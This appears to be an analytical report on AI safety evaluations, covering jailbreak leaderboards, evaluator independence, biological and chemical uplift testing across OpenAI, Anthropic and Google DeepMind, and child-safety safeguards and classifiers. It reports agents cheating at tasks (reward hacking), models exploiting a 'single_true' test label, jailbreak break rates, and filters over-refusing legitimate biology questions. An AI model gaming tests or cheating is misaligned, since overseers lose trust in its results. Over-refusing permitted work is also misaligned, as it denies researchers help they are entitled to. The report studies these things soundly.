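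For the first version, Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas including weapons, offensive cyber work, self-harm and child safety. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but a high-ranking model could still be poor at handling issues such as political persuasion.

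The index also combines the effects of model training and safety filters. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models on its own computers without safety filters. This is a sensible way to imitate a motivated attacker, who would also run an open model without filters. It is less useful for comparing how well companies trained their models, because a closed model's results may partly reflect filters that the open models were tested without.

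Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and gets attacks from its public competitions, which have paid out more than $1 million in prizes. It tests how well safeguards against weapons hold up, and also how models behave as agents. In its test of reward hacking, for example, it measures how often an agent cheats at an ordinary task. Its results for four November models are:

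| Model | Chemical safeguards, breaks per attempt | Biological safeguards, breaks per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | — | — | 18.6% |

On chemical weapons, Neon's safeguards broke about four times as often as Astra's. How much this difference matters in practice depends on how many times an attacker tries. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 44% of the time against Neon and 13% of the time against Astra. With 100 attempts, the figures would be over 99% for Neon and 76% for Astra. Astra is better protected, but a persistent attacker would probably still get through unless something else stopped them, such as having their account closed.

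In a 2 December news report, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) described large differences in how models behave as agents and noted that open models did worst. The report appears to be about Gray Swan's tracker. The results of a competition Gray Swan ran in November fit that pattern. Across the 24 models in the contest, the rate of successful attacks ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from NVIDIA.

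Rankings can change a lot from one test to another. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the weakest of the four models it tested, but F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked a later version, Grok 4.7, third, behind two Claude models. xAI may have strengthened its safeguards in between, or the F5 test may be easier for Grok. Because both the model and the test changed, the two rankings can't show which explanation is right.

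### Ties between testers and developers

Some of the outside organisations behind these comparisons have ties to AI developers. Gray Swan has red-teamed for OpenAI, whose models have the best results in the table above, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes FAR.AI's work with OpenAI and its testing of GPT-5's safeguards. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both build models, and its industry partners helped identify which harms to test first. Its supporting partners include Gray Swan, as well as Scale and Handshake, which have both tested models for Meta.

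This doesn't show that the results are wrong. EuroSafeAI's preliminary scores put Claude and GPT models above Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, and FAR.AI's test produced a similar ranking with different model versions and a different measure. But if most of the people able to test a model have worked for the same few companies, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some testers disclose their financial ties in detail. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 this non-profit evaluator received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as donations without conditions, and Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control. It took no money directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. These disclosures let readers judge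 whether 38% is too much.

Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that many members share funders and staff with each other and with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting work and pending job offers. It also can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get the next model early, and no declaration of financial interests would reveal that pressure.

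Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the way Anthropic allows independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. As long as developers can grant or refuse access as they like, they choose who tests their models. Covert tests and academic studies of released models avoid this problem, but the researchers who run them don't get early versions, helpful-only models or details of the safeguards. The testers who know most about a model therefore often have the most to lose by criticising it. A developer could partly remedy this by committing, before the results of the current test are in, to give the testers access to its next model. Evaluators could also share their private test sets with a rival that has no ties to that developer, so that the rival could repeat the work without making the attacks public.

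## Biological and chemical misuse

A developer can't test a biological attack directly, so it builds its safety argument in five steps. It works out who might try to make a weapon and where they would get stuck, tests whether the model helps at those points, compares the results with a threshold, adds safeguards if the model has reached it, and then has people try to break the safeguards. Even filters that never fail are little use if the threat model is mistaken and they block the wrong questions.

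### Where an attacker would get stuck

OpenAI bases its High threshold on a scenario in which a novice tries to produce a known pathogen. It thinks one of the main obstacles would be laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge (what people learn at the bench and rarely write down) and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed). On this view, the novice would need repeated help tailored to each failure. OpenAI therefore tests troubleshooting above all, and it worries more about a user who repeatedly gets harmful answers than about a single harmful answer getting through.

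The Critical threshold concerns an expert who wants to create a new pathogen. The company expects the expert's obstacles to include coming up with a good idea and turning it into a workable design. It has analysed three detailed scenarios for the novice and is developing four for the expert, partly with advice from a two-day workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. It keeps the novice scenarios private because they could help an attacker, but it has shown them to some outside reviewers.

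Chemical weapons get much less attention than biological ones, and most of the evidence behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's conclusions about "chemical and biological" risk is about biology. OpenAI uses its biology results as indicators for both fields. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had run no chemical tests, internal or external, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic included chemists among the experts who probed Mythos 5.1, but its automated tests for that model were all biological.

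### Four tests of laboratory know-how

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with human experts on four sets of questions:

| Test | Questions | Threshold and its basis | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, from 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54%, from 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
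| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80%, from expert consensus | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4%, from 12 scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied the virology questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and then gives four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so guessing hardly helps. Virologists averaged 22.1% on these questions.

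In ProtocolQA, testers insert a serious mistake into a published laboratory procedure, describe the failed result and ask how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its procedures come from scientists' own practice and aren't available online, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by recalling its training data. The tacit knowledge test is multiple choice, with questions that should be obscure to anyone who hasn't done the work or spoken to people who have.

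Three of the thresholds are at or near the 80th percentile of the experts tested. For tacit knowledge, OpenAI uses the score someone would get by always choosing the experts' most common answer. This is a harder standard because a group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's.

Astra's score on ProtocolQA, 41.36%, is strangely low. In its 2025 card for its browsing agent, *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI gave the median expert's score as 42% and reported that o3, an earlier model, had scored 43% with web access and without refusal training. That was before OpenAI removed more of the questions or answers that the model could have found online. It would be surprising if more than a year of progress had not improved models' ability to repair a procedure, so refusals, differences in set-up or the grading may be holding Astra's score down.

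### Counting refusals as successes

Astra refuses to answer some of the test questions. Marking these refusals wrong would understate the model's knowledge, so OpenAI counts them as successes, which makes the score an upper bound.

The adjustment matters most for tacit knowledge. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, or 54 when the company counts refusals and cautious, incomplete answers as correct. The threshold is 48, so Astra would have needed to get ten of those 16 questions right to reach it. It would have got about 14 if it had done as well on them as on the 44 it answered fully, and about four if it had guessed among the four options. It is plausible that Astra is above the threshold, but this assumes that those 16 questions weren't much harder than the rest.

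OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. Without the adjustment that gives credit for refusals, it would be above on two. But the 2025 card also gave the 80th-percentile expert's score on the tacit knowledge test as 63%, almost exactly Astra's unadjusted score. If OpenAI had used the same kind of threshold there as on the other tests, Astra would have been about level with it even without the adjustment.

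The adjustment can make a model that refuses more look more capable. Astra refused notably more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. The adjusted scores are therefore not a reliable measure of the trend in ability. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, and by that method an early version of Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test. Testing a helpful-only model would remove much of the guesswork.

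OpenAI is considering retiring both the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated. Recent models have all scored about as high as Astra on the tacit knowledge test once refusals are counted, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. A score of 48% on TroubleshootingBench may also be close to the ceiling, because ambiguous questions or strict grading can keep the highest achievable score well below 100%. If OpenAI retires both, two of the current four tests will remain, with Astra above the threshold on one and below it on the other.

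None of this proves that Astra could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI calls the High designation precautionary and says that laboratory studies may eventually change it. It reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent in 2025, when it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It decided that a series of improvements to its models, each seemingly minor, might together have put the model over the High threshold.

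### Why Astra is High but not Critical

OpenAI uses a different set of tests to judge whether a model reaches the Critical threshold. In these tests, the model predicts the results of real laboratory measurements. For risky areas that Astra would refuse to discuss, OpenAI uses scores from a helpful-only version of the model. Where there are two scores, the table gives the better one.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
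| --- | --- | --- |
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well existing bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves alongside its host's DNA (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should keep the High safeguards without treating the model as Critical. The tests deliberately cover subjects remote from weapons. The cell-entry data, for example, came from an experiment that academics had already run with particles that couldn't reproduce. This makes the tests safe to run, but it also means that scores reflect general biological reasoning more than the ability to design a dangerous virus.

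The thresholds are also tentative. OpenAI set the three newest after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, acknowledges that this was difficult, and expects to change them. It is also retiring a flawed test in which the model had to find the one protein in a group of five that binds to its target, without knowing that there was only one. Some versions worked this out from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". Astra still scored zero on that test, below its predecessor's 7.6%.

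SecureBio's own tests gave mixed results. Astra had the highest virology scores SecureBio had seen, but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of rare biological expertise (61.6% against 67.6%). Astra improved more clearly on long tasks. When SecureBio asked its helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the rebuilt models reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. In a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, the average score barely changed, but the model gave the first answer to earn full marks. SecureBio's experts doubted whether that answer would be practical.

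### Anthropic's experts overrule its automated tests

Anthropic calls its lower level CB-1 and its upper level CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has crossed CB-1, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as having done so because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones it treated that way. The automated tests support this decision. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where 0.80 counts as notable. Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe that remains with its safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible".

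The decision about CB-2 is harder to follow, because the model did well on both automated tests for that level. In one, the model sees RNA sequences with measured scores, then has to predict the scores of other sequences and design higher-scoring ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given the same task to 57 leading experts in the field since 2018. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 75th percentile at design and their 90th at prediction. In the other test, it outperformed a standard AI model built for proteins at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble.

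Anthropic decided against CB-2 because of what people found when working with the model. Experts rated how much it helped them on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

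The experts' comments are more informative than the scores. The model kept proposing the same design no matter how the experts prompted it. It accepted a badly framed question instead of challenging it, and some of its figures were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten. It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, a mistake that only someone who knows the literature would catch. Anthropic argues that a model with these faults can't replace a rare specialist.

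However, the testers mostly used a helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that these faults are somewhat worse in that version than in the finished model. The finished model may therefore be better at scientific work than the version whose faults kept it below CB-2. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence in that assessment.

In June, Anthropic had already described the CB-2 decision as "much less clear" than for earlier models in the card for the previous version, *Claude Fable 5*. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it restricted some legitimate but risky research biology without declaring that the model had reached CB-2. It did the same for Mythos 5.1. This seems a reasonable way to handle a close call, since the safeguards protect people whether or not the company classifies the model as CB-2. But it makes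 the threshold less important, because readers can no longer infer the safeguards from the level.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets its critical level at the point where a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It uses tests called early warning evaluations to check whether a model has reached a lower alert threshold, which is meant to be reached before the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, which may include stronger safeguards. It may also raise the alert threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level.

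In April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. The original threshold might have excluded an attack that killed a few people.

At least one model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, has reached the alert threshold for weapons of this kind. When it did so in 2025, Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but later analysis satisfied the company that it had not. The company then revised its framework to focus more on likely real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new version. Gemini 3 Pro did no worse than Deep Think on the virology test and better on some others, so the change of method probably explains at least part of the difference in results. The new method may well be better, but a reader who saw only the two results might think that the newer model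 knew less.

The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro came from multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and experts working through attack scenarios. For each stage of a scenario, the experts compared the model's help with an answer based only on the internet. In biology and chemistry, the model mainly saved time, and its answers lacked the detail needed to act on them. On nuclear subjects, its answers were generally accurate and actionable but offered little that wasn't already online. Most of this testing used a similar, earlier version of the model, with limited extra checks on the final one.

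### Do good answers lead to success in a laboratory?

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that the question-based tests arguably miss the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt that chatbots could lead to biological weapons. A person can know how an experiment should go and still fail to carry it out. Epoch AI is unsure how strong the sceptics' case is, and thinks that settling the question will probably take studies in which people attempt the physical work.

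Developers assess this risk partly by asking experts to judge how useful a model's help would be. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields, because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought less experienced users would still lack practical skills, and the model made errors that could cause even a semi-experienced person to lose months of work and thousands of dollars.

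SecureBio had eight staff try the same product, and two of its virologists spent about ten hours testing what information it could and would provide. They found it unusually good at tracking down obscure publications and at handling several parts of a request together. It correctly answered four of ten questions that required a thorough literature search, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Partway through testing, the product apparently changed and began answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, and its scores on two other tests fell below o3's. Experts from another firm, Signature Science, tested whether it could help design new threats and found no significant improvement over existing resources.

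Anthropic came closest to measuring whether a model can substitute for expertise. It gave five teams 16 hours for a defensive task, planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

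This casts some doubt on the judgment that Mythos 5.1 can't replace rare experts. But the exercise had only five teams and no comparison group working without the model, and nobody had to carry out the plans the teams produced. All the biologists had doctorates, so the exercise provides no evidence about novices.

The lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic concern people with little training, yet experts have repeatedly found that trained people benefit most. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro found that it could save time for technically trained users but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to others. Anthropic's reviewers saw that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward, which might explain the difference.

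A randomised trial with real laboratory work would be the best evidence on novices. Panoplia Laboratories ran one with funding and coordination from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some novices could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. Google DeepMind used the preliminary results in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro and counts the trial among the evidence that showed no dangerous uplift. It gives neither the number of participants nor the size of any effect, so readers can't tell whether the trial was large enough to detect a modest effect. OpenAI and Anthropic also mention uplift studies in their September cards without giving figures. These trials are slow, and the models tested are usually out of date by the time they end, but an old result would still be more useful to readers than a new one if only the old one included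 a sample size.

### Testing the safeguards

To limit biological misuse, OpenAI trains its model to refuse risky requests. A fast classifier also flags conversations about biology for a second model, which checks them more closely and can block an answer. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from these filters so that the same trick is less likely to get past both. Users who repeatedly seek risky help may lose access.

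This design follows from the threat model. If a novice needs tailored help many times, one successful jailbreak gets them only one answer, and each new attempt gives the company another chance to notice. The break rate Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards would then be less alarming than the chance of at least one success over many tries suggests. This reasoning fails against a universal jailbreak, which could give the attacker a steady supply of answers, and it is weaker against an expert who needs only one missing piece of information.

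On OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, Astra without its filters responded safely to 97.3% of high-risk biological requests and 98.2% of severe ones. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 5.8% and 10.3%, respectively, though the choice of prompts disadvantages older models. In OpenAI's ordinary biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use requests.

SecureBio got a much lower figure with its own questions. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The two organisations used different questions and may also disagree about what is too dangerous to answer. When SecureBio tested Sol, it also noted that the answers that get through vary a good deal in risk. Even so, Astra answered roughly one in six of the requests that an outside biosecurity group would have refused. OpenAI could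 explain much of the gap by saying which kinds of request it had deliberately allowed.

Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks in Astra and were told which layer had blocked their attempts. They found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The card explains how OpenAI applied those criteria to cyberattack, using a public hacking benchmark, but gives no equivalent measure for biology, so the result is harder to interpret in that field. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks covered both fields and used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on one type of AI chip, but the specific findings OpenAI reports concern cyberattack.

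Anthropic lists a bug bounty among its biological safeguards but does not report in the card how many people took part or what they found. Government institutes may know more, but SecureBio is the only outside biology tester named in the Astra card. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in Claude and GPT models and found none, which is useful independent evidence, but it tested earlier versions of the models.

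### Who sets the threshold, and how much stays secret

A developer that chooses its own test and threshold can reach a reassuring result without cheating, and the same kind of result can count as a warning at another company. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Dyno's data on virus shells to judge their upper levels, but they set very different thresholds. Anthropic counts a model as notable if it does better than ESM-2, the standard protein model. OpenAI's threshold is a correlation of 0.600, while a simple use of ESM-2 scores 0.288. OpenAI's model Astra scored 0.528, which is far above ESM-2 but below OpenAI's threshold. Astra's result doesn't show that it would have passed Anthropic's test, because OpenAI gave its model 5,000 labelled examples and Anthropic's had none.

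The companies can fairly reply that nobody else has set thresholds for them to adopt. OpenAI consulted outside experts about its own, and Anthropic treats its thresholds as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient", so a pass isn't conclusive. Independent experts could still set the thresholds before they see any scores. This would stop a company from adjusting them to fit a model it wants to release, though the thresholds could still be wrong.

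Secrecy makes the thresholds harder to challenge. Developers have good reason to withhold attack scenarios, test questions on dangerous pathogens and examples of answers that got past safeguards. Epoch AI accepts that this may explain some of the vagueness, but doubts that it explains all of it. Developers could safely publish much of what readers need. OpenAI gives the number of questions, the number of experts and the scoring rule for most of its High tests, and other companies could do the same for their uplift trials.

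Some reports have contained much less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted more than ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with human and AI scores for comparison, and none for DeepSeek's R1. Meta's card for Llama 4 listed chemical and biological weapons as a risk and described the testing in general terms, but it gave no results, so readers could not tell how close the model had come to any limit.

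### What the filters cost biologists

OpenAI restricts some help with risky laboratory work, including troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses. Most people who do such work have good reasons for it, but a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a failed experiment.

In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguards let through 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, Astra would block about 47 of every 1,000 similar harmless requests, while Sol would block about 10. Astra would also refuse about 167 more than Sol of every 1,000 requests that SecureBio wanted refused. Legitimate questions surely far outnumber dangerous ones in practice, so the trade-off is less favorable than if the two were equally common, when it would look good. The case for the stricter filter depends on how much worse it is to answer a dangerous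 request than to block a legitimate one.

Anthropic's users have complained as well. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, his review of an earlier card, that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sent users to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. He added that users can always see when the switch happens. For Fable 5.1 the substitute is the newer Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 Mythos 5.1 Biology Access*, a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs. A biologist whose question triggers the filter may therefore still get a useful answer instead of a refusal.

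Anthropic and OpenAI both offer looser filters to users they have vetted. Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards for individuals and organisations that pass its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent is for organisations, which must explain their intended use and accept continued monitoring, and even they can't get the most dangerous kinds of help. A large drug company can manage that paperwork easily, but a student or a researcher at a small institute may have to put up with blocked answers.

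## Child sexual abuse material

Developers can't have testers try to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with an image generator, because if the safeguard failed, the tester would have made an illegal picture. Keeping the results confidential, as developers can when experts question a model about viruses, wouldn't solve this. Partly because they can't run these tests, developers say much more about which protections they use against CSAM than about how often those protections fail.

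### Text, pictures and altered photographs

Child safety covers at least four kinds of harmful content, and which of them a model can produce depends largely on whether it makes text or pictures:

| Content | Text models | Image and video models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated pictures of abuse | Can't make them | Main risk |
| Altered photographs of real children | Can't make them | Main risk if users can upload photographs |
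| Sexualised writing about minors | Main risk | Small risk |
| Advice on grooming (gaining a child's trust in order to abuse them) | Main risk | Small risk |

Many products combine both kinds of model. A chatbot passes a user's request to an image generator, so a report on the language model may cover only part of what the product does. OpenAI reports on its image generators separately. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, says the safeguards build on those of the previous image model and add protections for new risks.

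The law doesn't treat all four kinds alike. US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so writing alone usually falls under obscenity law. Company rules tend to be broader. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video-model developer Runway, bans anything that "depicts, facilitates or promotes" the abuse or sexualisation of children. A model's output can therefore violate its developer's policy without being illegal.

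A good score on tests of how a model treats teenagers can't substitute for a CSAM score. When OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT gives sexual content to users under 18, it is trying to protect the user. In a CSAM test, the user may be an adult, and the child may be a stranger or imaginary. A chatbot could refuse to give teenagers any sexual content and still write sexual stories about children for adults.

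### Safeguards from training data to police reports

Developers can start by keeping abusive and sexual pictures out of the training data. OpenAI told a US senator in a letter that it filters out sexually explicit material during training. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public index of about five billion pictures that developers had used to train image generators. Removing abuse images may not be enough, because an image model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography might be able to produce CSAM without having seen any. This is a good reason to filter out adult material too, but researchers don't yet know how complete the filtering has to be.

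The next protection is to train the model to refuse requests for this material. On an open model, this and data filtering may be the only protections left, and users can undo the refusal training.

A developer that runs its own product can also use software to check what users upload and what the model produces. Hash matching turns each image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of abuse images that people have verified. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company matches uploads against files that its own child safety team has flagged and against a library from Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software. A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on any list, so hash matching can't find it. For new material, companies use classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. OpenAI has used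 Thorn's classifier on uploads and now has one of its own.

Smaller companies can use many of the same tools. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends matching software from Meta and YouTube, and lists of known files from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), including one for AI-generated CSAM. It also recommends a Google service that ranks images by how urgently a person should review them.

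Companies differ in how they treat users who break the rules. Runway bans them permanently. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a more gradual approach for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company shows a warning that points to specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI developed this approach with groups that work to prevent abuse, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. A warning may persuade some people to seek help before they harm a child, whereas a banned user can go to another service. But a determined offender can try again the next day. OpenAI could help settle whether warnings work better than bans by publishing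 how many people try again after a warning.

The last step is a report to NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, the national clearing house for such reports. US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI says its Child Safety Team reports every instance. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) states that a few companies make the overwhelming majority of reports to hotlines, while thousands of registered providers under-report or never report. ROOST develops free safety software, including Coop, a system for reviewing and reporting CSAM.

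Eight large companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, describe their progress on a shared set of child-safety principles in Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025). xAI is not among them. Thorn is well placed to judge this work, but it also supplies OpenAI with detection software, so it isn't a disinterested auditor.

### How often OpenAI's classifier misses abuse

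OpenAI (2026) published the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* on 16 November 2026. ROOST calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with NCMEC's help, on restricted data from past cases. It offers the classifier free to approved organisations, which must be able to review and report flagged images.

A classifier can miss an abusive image or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of abusive images it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A company can usually raise recall by setting the classifier to flag more images, but then its reviewers have to look at more harmless ones.

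*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abuse of Black children roughly two and a half to four times as often. If real traffic resembles the test set, Black children are less likely to be found and helped. The tags are estimates based on US racial categories, which don't correspond neatly to how people look, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

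OpenAI also found weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and it has not tested the classifier on video. Rodriguez and colleagues credit the company for publishing unfavorable results, and note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better because their makers don't publish model cards. Camille François, a co-author of the article, works with ROOST, OpenAI's partner for the launch. Another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, helped invent the model card.

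Precision is harder to carry over from a test to a real product, because it depends on how rare abusive images are in each. Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 100 are abusive. A classifier that caught 85 of the 100 and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless images would produce about 1,085 flags, of which only 8% would be correct. On a test set split evenly between abusive and harmless images, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%.

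OpenAI therefore also tried the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about the same number of abusive ones. That would nearly double the precision, which is the share of flagged images that are abusive, and spare reviewers from looking at many images unnecessarily. But the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

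Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that sound comparable but aren't:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is a measure of precision, but only for the images about which the classifier was most certain.
- invideo AI banned a user in one of every four flagged cases. Some of the other three may have been false alarms, and others may have broken a rule without justifying a ban.
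- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, for one kind of image.

None of these figures measures how often an image generator produces CSAM. To estimate that, a developer would also need to know how often the generator refuses such requests. Suppose 1,000 people ask for abusive images and the generator produces ten. An output filter with a recall of 85% would let through one or two of them, and one with a recall of 61% would let through about four. A filter also only helps if it is run, and OpenAI doesn't run this classifier automatically when other companies generate content through its main interfaces, so those companies have to send each image for a separate check.

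### What Anthropic and xAI report

In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, child safety was among the areas that the claude.ai system prompt improved most. The company's experts found that Mythos 5.1 had a general fault of helping users before establishing what they wanted, which could be serious in this field. A parent, a novelist and an abuser might all ask how adults win children's trust, and their purposes may become clear only after several messages.

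The system prompt is a reasonable fix for claude.ai, but a children's tutoring app or a role-play service built on the API doesn't automatically get the same protection. Anthropic could reduce the risk by training the behaviour into the model. It could also publish the child-safety wording of its prompt for other companies to copy, and report how much of the improvement they could expect from it.

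The company's headline figures for single messages can't show how well the model handles child safety, because they are averages over 16 policy areas. A separate child-safety score would also need to be reported with the number of conversations tested, because a model that behaved well in all of 50 independent conversations could still fail in about 6% of similar ones.

xAI gives less evidence. In its September 2025 card for Grok 4 Fast, it only lists CSAM among the requests that it trained the model to refuse, without a separate result. That statement also concerns a language model, while the trouble that came a few months later was with pictures.

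### Why outside testers can't simply try it

Testers can keep a model's harmful outputs as evidence for most other harms, but with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), making or keeping that evidence is itself a crime in many countries. Deleting an image without looking at it may not protect the tester, because the offence may be complete once the image has been made.

US federal law provides a narrow defence for a person who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. Someone who comes across an image by accident may be able to rely on this defence, but a tester can't safely do so, because measuring a low failure rate takes hundreds of deliberate attempts to produce an image.

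Testers have found partial substitutes. They can test text models on written requests, where the legal risk is usually lower, though not zero. For image models, they can use proxy prompts, which ask for something lawful that depends on related abilities or safeguards. For example, a tester can check whether a product will undress a consenting adult in a photograph. If it will, its protection against doing the same to a child depends on recognising the child's age. This test doesn't measure how often that recognition fails.

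Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* distinguishes classifiers trained on real abuse material from proxies that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. A company can build such a proxy without access to illegal images, but the proxy can miss abuse that involves no nudity and can misclassify images when the age estimate is wrong.

OpenAI could measure its classifier only because NCMEC is legally authorised to hold the real material. OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of detection tools. These projects test only detection. Testing whether a generator can be made to produce the material requires a change in the law.

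### Legal exemptions for testers

The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards legal protection for people who test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material. On 12 November 2025, ministers announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let them authorise testers. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, these could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. The IWF supported the change because testers risked committing an offence if they inadvertently created an illegal image.

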